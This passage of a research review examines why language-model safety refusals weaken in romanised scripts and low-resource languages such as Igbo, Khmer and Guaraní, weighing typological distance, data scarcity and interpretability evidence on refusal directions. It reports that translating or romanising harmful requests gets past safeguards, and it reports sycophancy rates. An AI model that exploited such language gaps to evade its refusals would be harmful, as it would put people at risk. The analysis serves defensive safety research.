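Models can also be more familiar with a language in Latin letters than in its usual script. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), a study of derogatory Bangla expressions, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b understood 96 percent of the romanised versions and only 79 percent of those in Bangla script. The study attributes the difference to a bias in the training data towards web text in Latin letters.

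Training on one script does not automatically carry over to another. Kabir and colleagues trained a small classifier on prompts in Bangla script, and it scored 87.2 on that script but only 39.4 on romanised prompts. A version trained only on romanised prompts scored 80.2 on those and 44.7 on Bangla script. Training on both scripts, together with text that mixed in words from other languages, gave scores of 87.8 and 84.4. These scores are probably higher than they would be in real use, because most of the safe test prompts were product reviews in fixed templates, which are easy to recognise. But the templates do not explain why the single-script versions did so much worse on the script they had not seen.

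It is less clear whether large language models represent romanised and native-script text separately. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent concepts similarly in both scripts, while *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports separate internal features for romanised text.

Bin Safi's results give a rough estimate of the safety gap that remains when misunderstood requests are excluded. Among answers that addressed the request, the share of refusals fell from 94 percent in Arabic script to 84 percent when Arabic was written in Latin letters. The same change in Hindi lowered it from 94 to 79 percent. In English, replacing letters with digits did not reduce the share of refusals. The remaining gap of 10 to 15 points is much smaller than the original 61 to 68 points, and some of it may reflect partial misunderstanding.

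The remaining gap varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B addressed about a third of the romanised Hindi requests but refused only about a quarter of that third. It gave specific harmful content in 4.5 percent of all its answers to romanised Hindi requests, the highest rate for any model on rewritten requests. Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in the study, refused 74 percent of the romanised Arabic requests, more than any other model, but gave harmful answers to 4 percent of them, which was also the highest share. Better comprehension alone could therefore make romanised requests riskier.

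## Does a language's distance from English matter?

A language's distance from English probably matters less than how much text exists in that language, but distance is the least tested of the five explanations. Models refuse most harmful requests in Japanese, whose grammar is very unlike that of English. They are much less cautious in Igbo and Haitian Creole, which use Latin letters and put the verb between subject and object, as English does. No known study has compared refusal rates with a measure of typological distance while holding the amount of text constant.

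The hypothesis is that refusals learned in English carry over best to languages that are structurally similar to English. If so, a model should be less safe in a structurally distant language than in a closer one, even when it was trained on equal amounts of text in both.

### How do researchers calculate distance?

Many studies use URIEL, a database that combines the *World Atlas of Language Structures* with several other sources. It describes each language as a list of features, with a 1 for each feature the language has and a 0 for each one it lacks. *A study of conceptual language similarity* (2023) used 289 such features, which cover sentence structure and sounds. Five are enough to show the method:

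| Feature | English | Swahili | Japanese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb before object | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Object before verb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prepositions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Postpositions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjective before noun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One common formula is

cosine distance = 1 − (features that both languages have) ÷ √(features of one × features of the other)

English and Japanese have three features each and share one, so their distance is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. Swahili is only 0.18 from English. Hindi is as far from English as Japanese is, although Hindi and English belong to the same family.

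The measured distance depends on the formula. If we count the share of features on which two languages differ, Japanese is 0.80 from English instead of 0.67. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (2024) found that the documentation for URIEL and the documentation for its software tool give different formulas.

Missing data is a bigger problem. If the database had no entry for Swahili adjectives and the calculation skipped that row, Swahili would appear identical to English. URIEL has no typological data for 31 percent of its languages, according to *URIEL+* (2024). Researchers often fill such gaps with values from similar languages, and *Less is More* (2025) describes several ways to do this. But a value taken from another language hides whatever is unusual about the language being measured, and gaps are probably most common in little-studied languages, where safety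 protections are often weakest.

### Why might distance weaken refusals?

If a language's grammar is similar to English, a model could more easily process a harmful request as it would the English version, and so refuse it. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, cites evidence that similarity between languages predicts how well training carries over from one to another, even after accounting for the amount of data. Similarity in word order is an especially good predictor.

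Similar languages also seem to lead to similar models. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models each trained on a single language and measured how similarly they represented the same sentences. Across 36 pairs of languages, this similarity correlated at −0.60 with distance in sentence structure, −0.45 with distance in ancestry and −0.21 with distance in sounds. Structure accounts for about 36 percent of the variation. However, nine languages are enough to form 36 pairs, so the pairs are not independent and provide weaker evidence than 36 independent pairs would.

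Neither result concerns refusals, and findings about how models handle safety internally fit the hypothesis less well. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) looked for internal features that respond to harmful requests and measured, for each pair of languages, what share of the features found in either language appeared in both. In a Qwen model, the overlap was highest between Arabic and Russian, at 52 percent, although the two differ in family, script and structure. In the late layers of the same model, English's overlap with any other language was at most 12.5 percent.

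### What does the 79-language study show?

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. To set aside requests that a model already answers unsafely in English, Migone calculated

bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English

The mean rates ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent, and unsafe answers were concentrated in certain language families.

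The bypass rate does not measure the size of the safety gap. If a model gave an unsafe answer to a random 20 percent of requests in every language, its bypass rate would be 20 percent even though its safety gap was zero. The rates also don't rank the models reliably. Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone used other ways of conditioning on English safety with the same answers.

Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data for AI (Welo Data, 2026) and so has an interest in the subject. The company had already published a report with nearly the same title, covering the same number of languages and models. MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* names David Harper, a data scientist at the company, as the report's lead author.

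Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 percent higher in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, two groups spoken in Africa, than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate in the Indo-European languages were 30 percent, for example, the rate in the African ones would be 41 to 45 percent.

Welo Data also tested basic word order and found no meaningful effect, though it gives no figures. This is the closest thing to a test of the distance hypothesis, because all the languages other than English are low-resource, but word order is only a small part of a language's structure. The family results are consistent with this finding. Many Niger-Congo languages, including Swahili, Igbo and Yoruba, share English's basic word order, while Indo-European languages such as Hindi and Bengali put the verb last. Welo Data suggests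 that the differences between families follow the availability of data.

Translation errors may also explain part of the pattern across language families. All ten models received the same machine translations, so a badly garbled translation could affect them all in a similar way. Migone acknowledges that the ordering of families that the models share is confounded with degenerate translations. The differences between models remained after every control, and translation alone can't explain them because the models read the same text. They show that models cope differently with these languages, but not that distance from English is the reason.

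Languages more distant from English may also be translated less well. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) studied NLLB-200, a translation program that several safety studies use. When the program translated from English into Swahili or Kikuyu, which share English's basic word order, its attention was concentrated on a few nearby words. For Somali, where the verb comes last, its attention was spread over more of the sentence. The study suggests that this could lower the quality of Somali translations, but did not establish that it does. If it does, researchers who test a model with such translations could mistake translation errors caused by word order for a weakness in the model's safety training.

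### Indian and European languages: two different experiments

Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Lost in Translation? A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms* that safety weakens with linguistic distance from English. They tested three open-weight models in English and five Indian languages, using 280 prompts per language, and bilingual reviewers corrected the translations. The paper's figures for European languages come from a 2025 study by Derner and Batistič.

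| Experiment | Language | Harmful (%) | Refused (%) | Refused, compared with English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derner and Batistič | English | 4.7 | 82.7 | |
| | French | 4.0 | 83.0 | +0.3 |
| | Spanish | 1.3 | 86.3 | +3.6 |
| | German | 3.7 | 80.7 | −2.0 |
| Shukla and colleagues | English | 4.7 | 39.3 | |
| | Hindi | 6.1 | 43.8 | +4.5 |
| | Marathi | 10.4 | 40.7 | +1.4 |
| | Assamese | 10.2 | 29.9 | −9.4 |
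| | Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | −17.3 |
| | Kannada | 21.1 | 21.4 | −17.9 |

Hindi appears far less safe than French mostly because the figures come from different experiments. Even in English, the refusal rate was 82.7 percent in the experiment that tested French and 39.3 percent in the one that tested Hindi. Shukla and colleagues, who ran the Hindi experiment, found slightly more refusals in Hindi than in English. They call their comparison of French and Hindi conceptual and leave a controlled one to future work, but they also describe it as strong quantitative evidence.

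Harmful answers were more than four times as common in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Distance from English does not explain this well. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and Marathi, while Kannada belongs to the unrelated Dravidian family, yet Gujarati's results are almost the same as Kannada's and very different from Hindi's. A shortage of text or the languages' separate scripts would fit this pattern better.

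Many answers were neither refusals nor harmful. When asked in Kannada for help with a scam, one model described the Kannada language. Shukla and colleagues argue that such answers are much less common in English, but subtracting the rates of refusals and harmful answers leaves 56 percent of answers in both English and Gujarati.

### Do family and script predict sycophancy?

Shah and colleagues used a regression to look for effects beyond the amount of text in their study of sycophancy in 38 languages:

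sycophancy rate = baseline + effect of tier + effect of family + effect of script + error

R² is the share of the variation between languages that a formula accounts for. Adding language family and script to a formula based on resource tier raised R² by 0.175 to 0.312, depending on the model. Shah and colleagues take this as confirmation that a language's structural properties affect sycophancy.

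But R² cannot fall when researchers add information to a regression, and in practice it rises even if the information is meaningless. Each additional family or script needs its own column of ones and zeros. With 37 independent columns, the formula would fit all 38 languages perfectly, whatever the columns contained. *Adjusted R²* corrects for this:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (n − 1) ÷ (n − p − 1)

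In the formula, n is the number of languages and p is the number of columns. Resource tier needs two columns. The number for family and script depends on how Shah and colleagues grouped the languages, but 15 to 20 independent columns is plausible because just 13 of the 38 languages use 12 different scripts. The table applies the formula to both possibilities.

| Model | R²: tier only | R²: family and script added | Adjusted: tier only | Adjusted: 15 columns added | Adjusted: 20 columns added |
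|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.324 | 0.610 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.610 | 0.785 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.333 | 0.646 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.672 | 0.875 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.479 | 0.745 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Sarvam-M | 0.716 | 0.905 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Adding language family and script gives the regression 20 extra columns. Adjusted R², which corrects for the added columns, rises only in Mistral and Sarvam-M. In Llama, R² nearly doubles, but adjusted R² does not rise. Family and script may well be informative in Mistral and Sarvam-M, but the evidence for the other four models is weak.

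Even a real improvement would be hard to interpret because of *collinearity*, which means that the supposed causes occur together. In this invented example, languages A to D either have plenty of text and use Latin letters, or have almost no text and use a script of their own:

| Language | Almost no text | Own script | Sycophancy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 25 |
| B | no | no | 25 |
| C | yes | yes | 55 |
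| D | yes | yes | 55 |
| E | yes | no | 50 |

Without language E, a regression cannot separate the effect of the lack of text from the effect of the script, because any split that adds up to 30 points fits the data perfectly. Language E has almost no text but uses Latin letters, so its rate shows that the lack of text adds 25 points and the script adds 5.

The real data has few languages like E. Shah and colleagues report that isolated scripts, such as those of Khmer, Lao and Burmese, predict more sycophancy, but these three languages are all in the tier with the least data. A column that applies to only one language also lets the regression match that language's rate exactly, which raises R² without testing anything.

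The regression contains no measure of distance either. It puts Hindi and Spanish in the same family, although their sentence structures differ considerably. Replacing the family and script labels with URIEL distance would require only one extra column and would test the hypothesis much more directly.

### Languages that separate distance from data

Comparing individual languages can help where regressions fail. For each language, the table shows how often the commercial agents in Nawal and colleagues' study fetched a harmful web page, alongside the amount of text in mC4, one proxy for pretraining data.

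| Language | Family | Script | Position of the verb | Text in mC4 (billion tokens) | Harmful requests with a fetch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Sino-Tibetan | Chinese | middle | 40 | 44.0 |
| Hindi | Indo-European | Devanagari | end | 24 | 43.4 |
| Swahili | Niger-Congo | Latin | middle | 1 | 55.0 |
| Igbo | Niger-Congo | Latin | middle | 0.09 | 73.3 |

The agents were least cautious in Igbo, which uses Latin letters and the same basic word order as English but has very little text available. They were more cautious in Hindi, which differs from English in both script and word order. Swahili and Igbo belong to the same language family, so family doesn't explain the 18-point difference between them. The amount of text may explain it, since Swahili has about eleven times as much.

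Haitian Creole resembles English in some ways. Most of its vocabulary comes from French, and it puts the verb between the subject and the object, as English does. Yet the average fetch rate for Haitian Creole and Lao is about 78 percent, higher than for Igbo. Distance from English is unlikely to be the main reason protections are weaker in some languages.

Japanese and Korean are very distant from English but have plenty of text. The three open-weight models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused about 76 percent of harmful requests in Japanese, compared with an average of 46 percent in Swahili and Yoruba. They refused less often in Japanese than in Chinese and Russian, mainly because of Llama, so distance may still have some effect. For Korean, the best evidence comes from Anthropic, which found minimal differences between seven languages, including Korean and English, for Claude Mythos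 Preview.

Safety can also differ widely between languages of the same family. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that safety behaviour was more stable in Swahili than in Twi, although both are Niger-Congo languages. Tajik and Belarusian are both Indo-European, but Qwen2.5-14B complied with harmful requests far more often in Tajik. It complied about as often in Tajik as in Bashkir, a Turkic language. All three languages use Cyrillic letters. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* links such differences to how strongly the model's safety training has taken hold in each language.

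A close relationship to English does not guarantee protection. In a breakdown by Marx and Dunaiski, native speakers trying to get harmful answers from Gemini succeeded in 25 of 26 conversations in Afrikaans and 9 of 13 in English. GPT-4o and Grok did about equally badly in both languages. The English sample is so small that one conversation changes the rate by almost 8 points, but nothing suggests that Afrikaans benefits from being a Germanic language.

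A language's closeness to English can make a model more dangerous if it helps the model understand harmful prompts more than it helps the model refuse them. The six models that Anyanwu and colleagues tested understood an average of 68 percent of the prompts in Nigerian Pidgin and 40 percent in Yoruba. They gave harmful answers to 31 percent in Pidgin and 19 percent in Yoruba.

The best evidence for the hypothesis that distance from English matters is still that Apertus 70B was less safe in Polish and Hungarian than in Dutch and Danish. Gemma 4 31B did not show this pattern.

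### Do English refusals carry over better to closer languages?

These comparisons don't show how each model learned to refuse. An experiment by Shen and colleagues avoids this problem because one version of Llama 2 learned only from English safety examples. The harmful rate in the table excludes irrelevant answers.

| Version of Llama 2 | English (%) | Chinese (%) | Spanish (%) | Portuguese (%) | French (%) |
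|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 86 | 76 | 79 | 76 | 70 |
| Trained on English examples only | 43 | 68 | 73 | 68 | 76 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 30 | 43 | 36 | 35 | 34 |

The English examples halved the harmful rate in English but had little effect elsewhere. The rate fell by 8 points in Chinese and Portuguese and 6 in Spanish, and rose by 6 in French. If closeness to English helped, the rate should have fallen more in the three European languages than in Chinese. Llama 2 Chat's results fit the hypothesis better, since its rate is 7 to 9 points higher in Chinese than in the European languages. But this is weak evidence, because Chinese is the only distant language in the table and also has a different script.

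Newer models do not show a clear advantage for closer languages either. When Bu and colleagues trained Qwen on English comparisons alone, safety improved far more in Bengali and Urdu, which unlike English put the verb last, than in Swahili.

### How could researchers test distance directly?

None of the closest existing studies fully answers this question. Zhou and colleagues describe a study by Song and colleagues that covers 55 languages and links differences in safety to word formation and language family. But that study mixed languages between the request and the answer, so it does not measure how models respond to ordinary requests in each language.

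Researchers could run a first test on Apertus with little extra work, because they already have its harm rates in 59 languages other than English and the amount of pretraining text for each. They could add each language's distance from English and check whether it helps predict the harm rate after accounting for the amount of text. Using two predictors for 59 languages would avoid most of the problems with the sycophancy regression, provided that the researchers also accounted for the languages used in safety training.

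One way to test the effect of grammar is to change it within English, which keeps the script and most of the vocabulary the same. In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used one model to rewrite ordinary test questions in 38 varieties of English and a second to check that each change preserved the meaning. The changes included writing "fishs" for "fish" and leaving out a preposition. Accuracy fell by up to 12.5 percent in regional dialects and 46.3 percent in the English of non-native speakers, although the non-native versions also used simpler words. The same method could show whether unusual grammar makes models refuse less often. Lucas and colleagues' work on guard models suggests that grammar may matter, but that further training can remove most of its effect.

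Unusual English is also rare in training text, so this approach would not completely separate the effect of structure from that of data, but artificial languages could. Researchers could train a small model on English and equal amounts of text in two invented languages with the same vocabulary, one with English word order and the other with the verb at the end, then teach it to refuse harmful requests in English only. If the model understood both invented languages equally well but refused more often in the one with English word order, structure alone would be the cause.

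## What fails inside the model when it answers a request it would refuse in English?

Models often detect that a request in a low-resource language is harmful, but too weakly to refuse it. In the languages with the least text, they may not detect the harm at all. The evidence comes from open-weight models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, because outside researchers can't examine the internal activity of commercial models.

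When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer that it would refuse in English, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm but not refused. The answers can look the same, but the remedies differ. A model that didn't detect the harm has to learn more Khmer, while one that did needs only a stronger link between detecting harm and refusing.

### How do researchers find harm in a model's activity?

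As a model reads a request, each layer produces thousands of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. The activations at the end can reflect the whole request, so researchers usually use those to compare requests.

To find a *harmfulness direction*, they run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

difference = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

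Dividing the difference by its length gives the direction. Suppose that activations consisted of only two numbers, with an average of (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3), its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the direction is (0.8, 0.6). A *projection* measures how far a request's activations lie along this direction:

harmfulness score = 0.8 × first number + 0.6 × second number

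A request with activations (6, 2) scores 6.0, and one with (2, 1) scores 2.2. A high score means the request resembles the harmful group in whatever way the two groups differed. If the harmful requests were also longer, the score would partly measure length.

To find the closely related *refusal direction*, some researchers compare requests the model refused with requests it answered. Others compare harmful requests with harmless ones and choose the difference that affects refusals most.

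A score by itself shows only a correlation. To test for causation, researchers strengthen or weaken the activity along a direction while the model writes its answer. If this changes the number of refusals much more than doing the same along a random direction, the activity helps cause refusals.

### Languages seem to share a route to refusal

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests in 14 languages. Refusal directions computed from English, German, Chinese and Thai requests each strongly affected refusals in the other languages. The directions were also roughly parallel. Models therefore don't seem to learn a separate way of refusing for each language.

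If the route is shared, something else must explain the gap. Wang and colleagues propose that models separate harmful from harmless requests less cleanly outside English. They measured this with the *silhouette score*, which compares how close each request is to its own group with how close it is to the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

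| Language | Complied with harmful requests (%) | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 |

The separation between harmful and harmless requests is best in English, but it doesn't predict refusals in the other languages. Yoruba has the second-highest separation score but by far the highest compliance rate. The researchers attribute this to harmful Yoruba requests lying close together but not far from the harmless ones.

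The proposal fits Qwen2.5-14B better. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports scores of 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir, the three languages in which the model complied most often. Strengthening the English refusal direction lowered compliance from 25 to 1 percent in Belarusian, but only from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik requests had no reliable effect in any language.

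Two further studies disabled parts of a model and found that it uses some of the same parts to refuse in English and in other languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced connected groups of neurons that are active when a model refuses. When they disabled the groups that other languages share with English, Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to translated requests rose from 31 to 53 percent. Disabling the same number of random connections had no effect. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for individual neurons.

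Miao and colleagues conclude that models understand harmful requests in other languages, but that this understanding doesn't trigger a refusal. They illustrate this with a model that correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a language and then answers a harmful request in it. The example shows that the model has some ability in the language, but not that it recognised the harm.

Of the five explanations, a shortage of pretraining text fits best with the shared route, because the shortage would keep requests in languages the model barely knows from reaching that route reliably.

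### Harm can register too weakly to trigger a refusal

Aziz and colleagues tested the two possibilities most directly. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each of their three models refused, averaged over the languages in each tier.

| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource | 85.6 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 87.9 |
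| 7 medium-resource | 74.4 | 69.8 | 92.5 | 78.9 |
| 6 low-resource | 28.8 | 32.5 | 70.3 | 43.9 |

The researchers computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined. Weakening this direction removed most refusals in all three models. The researchers then used it to score requests in all 23 languages.

The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The measure was *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, including Amharic, where Qwen refused only 4 percent of the harmful requests.

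Harmful requests scored lower on average in the low-resource languages. Suppose that a model refuses any request with a score above 5. If most harmful requests score below 5 but above every harmless request, the scores separate the two groups perfectly, yet the model still answers most of the harmful requests.

| Language | Scores of harmless requests | Scores of harmful requests | Harmful requests refused |
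|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Khmer | −3, −2, −2, −1, −1 | 2, 3, 4, 4, 6 | 1 of 5 |

In both languages, every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 1. But four of the five harmful Khmer requests fall below the threshold. With a threshold of 1 for Khmer, the model would refuse all five and still answer every harmless request.

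Aziz and colleagues found behaviour consistent with a single cut-off in the harmfulness signal, although a real model doesn't have one. When they artificially raised this signal, refusals in low-resource languages recovered in many cases, but these languages needed a larger increase than high-resource languages did.

Detecting harm in this sense is much easier than understanding a request. The harmful requests came from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two groups differ in topic as well as harm. A model that recognised only the Khmer word for "bomb" might still score a harmful request above a harmless one. This would explain how harm can be detected in small models even though Nawal and colleagues found that these models usually can't state the goal of a request in a low-resource language.

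### Can a few examples repair the threshold?

Aziz and colleagues used this finding to build a fix. A small classifier uses the model's activations along ten directions learned from high-resource languages to predict whether a request is harmful. They calibrate its threshold with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. If the classifier labels a request harmful, the method strengthens the harmfulness direction while the model answers. Otherwise, it weakens the direction to avoid false refusals. The method does not change the model's parameters.

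The next table gives averages over the three models and six low-resource languages. Selectivity is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. CAST and AdaSteer are earlier methods that the researchers adapted to use the same data.

| Method | Harmful refused (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Repair without target-language examples | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
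| Repair with 32 + 32 examples | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST with the same examples | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer with the same examples | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

CAST was no more selective than leaving the models unmodified, and AdaSteer made them refuse more than half of the harmless requests. The new method did much better, but the models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests.

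Llama was an exception. The repair lowered its selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0 points without examples in the target language, but raised it to 41.5 with them. Llama's scores evidently shift in ways that don't show up in high-resource languages.

The repair also worked on harmful requests that Indonesian speakers had written or edited. Across two varieties of Indonesian and three related languages, the refusal rate rose from 6 to 68 percent in Qwen, from 15 to 89 percent in Gemma and from 16 to 60 percent in Llama. That test set contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure whether false refusals rose too.

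The repair's effect on general ability is hard to judge. The models' scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test barely changed, but they were only 23 to 35 percent before the repair. Guessing would give about 25 percent, so the scores had little room to fall.

Sixty-four examples are far too few to teach a model Khmer. The repair's success therefore supports the safety-training explanation, which is that the models had usable information about harm but their training had not connected it firmly enough to refusal. A shortage of pretraining text may still explain why the signal was weak.

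The results give little support to explanations based on script or distance from English. In Gemma, a classifier calibrated in one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others, with average F1 scores of 0.912 in the same language and 0.908 in a different one. The drop in F1 was larger in Qwen and largest in Llama, but it did not consistently follow script or language family in any of the models.

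### In which languages does the harm fail to register?

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found signs of both failures. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages, using 385 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one. For example, a request to write a letter inciting violence is paired with one about encouraging peace. This is a stricter test than comparing unrelated requests, because the paired requests have nearly the same format and length.

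The study sorts languages into four tiers, from most to least text. In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), a classifier trained on the models' activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests, with an AUC of at least 0.85. The models often answered the harmful ones anyway, which Ifebi and colleagues attribute to a harm signal too weak to trigger refusal. In the fourth tier, the signal itself broke down. The classifier did little better than chance on Yoruba and Zulu in the late layers, and in Guaraní, a language of Paraguay and its neighbours, harmful and harmless requests overlapped almost completely in every layer.

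The second failure points to pretraining, since resetting a threshold can't help if the two groups overlap. The researchers also describe this failure in romanised text, which would mean the writing system matters. But they show how well models separate the two groups only for ordinary translations, and Bin Safi found that models can recover some of the meaning of romanised requests when asked.

Harmful and harmless requests were less clearly separated in Swahili than in the other third-tier languages, and Qwen failed to refuse 96 percent of the harmful Swahili requests. This may be partly because Swahili is grouped with Hindi, which has far more text. Yet in Yoruba, a fourth-tier language, Qwen failed to refuse only 75 percent of harmful requests. Yoruba may only look safer, because Qwen also refused 40 percent of the harmless Yoruba requests that Aziz and colleagues sent it.

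These rates probably overstate how often the models gave harmful help, because they include off-topic answers.

The researchers also compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in English and in other languages. The angle between them was close to 90 degrees in the fourth tier, so the two directions had almost nothing in common. But it was 40 to 65 degrees even in the first tier, which includes French and German, even though these models usually refuse in those languages. A large angle therefore doesn't by itself prevent refusals. Sampling error can also produce a large angle, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

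### How much of the English signal reaches four African languages?

A study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili found an even weaker connection to English. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, researchers computed the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in each language and measured how much of the English difference it contains:

retained signal = (English difference · other difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

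The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. A value of 100 percent means the full English signal is present, and a negative value means harmful prompts move the activations slightly the opposite way. The table gives results for direct translations, measured at layer 16.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
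| Hausa | −1.6 | −0.6 | 1.0 |
| Amharic | −7.4 | 2.1 | −1.2 |
| Swahili | 27.3 | −7.4 | −1.1 |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the signal. Versions of the prompts adapted to local culture gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the models encode the meaning of the prompts but don't route it to their safety mechanisms. That would favour the safety-training explanation.

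The choice of harmless prompts weakens this conclusion. The English ones came from a dataset about prompt safety, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the others from instruction datasets. The differences therefore reflect the type of text as well as harm. Suppose that a model represents harm identically in English and Twi, as a component of length 1, but that the English difference also contains an unrelated component of length 3 from the choice of datasets. If these components are perpendicular and the Twi difference contains nothing similar to the second one, the retained signal is

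1² ÷ (1² + 3²) = 10%

The formula would then show a loss of 90 percent although the model represents harm in exactly the same way.

The evidence that the models understood the prompts is also doubtful. As proof, the paper cites a Swahili answer in which Mistral complies with a harmful request, but according to the note beside that example, the model failed to understand one version of the prompt and had limited understanding of the other. The researchers acknowledge that the study includes no causal tests.

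The paper lists token fragmentation as another possible distortion, especially in Amharic. Fragmentation can't be the main reason for the low values, because Hausa also retained almost nothing and tokenizers split it far less. Script can't be the main reason either, since Hausa and Twi both use Latin letters.

### What can go wrong after the harm registers?

In a model that knows the languages well, the problem may arise later. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, an Indian model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The study used 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

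In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions were nearly the same in all six languages. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages. The five Indian languages use five scripts and belong to two unrelated families, so neither script nor language family seems to change how this model represents harm.

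Refusing a request is a separate step from recognizing that it is harmful. The change in activations that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and was largest in the last layers. Strengthening the harmfulness direction still caused refusals. When the researchers did this at every token the model wrote, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. A random direction of equal strength produced refusals in about 13 percent of cases.

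The model's processing of the languages seems to diverge between these steps. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harm. English and an Indian language shared five to seven of these experts in the middle of the network, but at most two in the last layer. The researchers see this as a possible cause of the gap, but they did not test whether increasing the overlap would close it.

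They conclude that the gap is not a failure to detect harm. That is probably too strong, because the harm signal was 50 to 70 percent larger in English than in the Indian languages. Aziz and colleagues found the same weakening, and it could account for some of the missing refusals.

Of the five explanations, these results best support the one about safety training. The model was built for these languages and often reasoned about the requests in English, so poor understanding is unlikely to be the main problem. The results provide little evidence about languages such as Twi, which the model was not built to handle. A partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B found a similar gap, with the model complying with 7 percent of requests in English and 28 percent in the Indian languages. It also found the same loss of shared experts towards the last layer.

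### Do languages, models or methods explain the disagreement?

Differences between languages partly explain why studies disagree about whether models detect harm in non-English requests. Sarvam-30B clearly detects harm in the languages it was trained to serve, while Guaraní and Bashkir have very little text. But language differences can't explain why harmful Yoruba requests were detectable in one study and barely detectable in another, since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

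The difference in results is more likely due to the methods. Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with unrelated harmless ones and took measurements in the middle of the network. Ifebi and colleagues used closely matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and their Yoruba results were worst in the late layers. A model that recognises only the topic of a request could do well on the first test and badly on the second.

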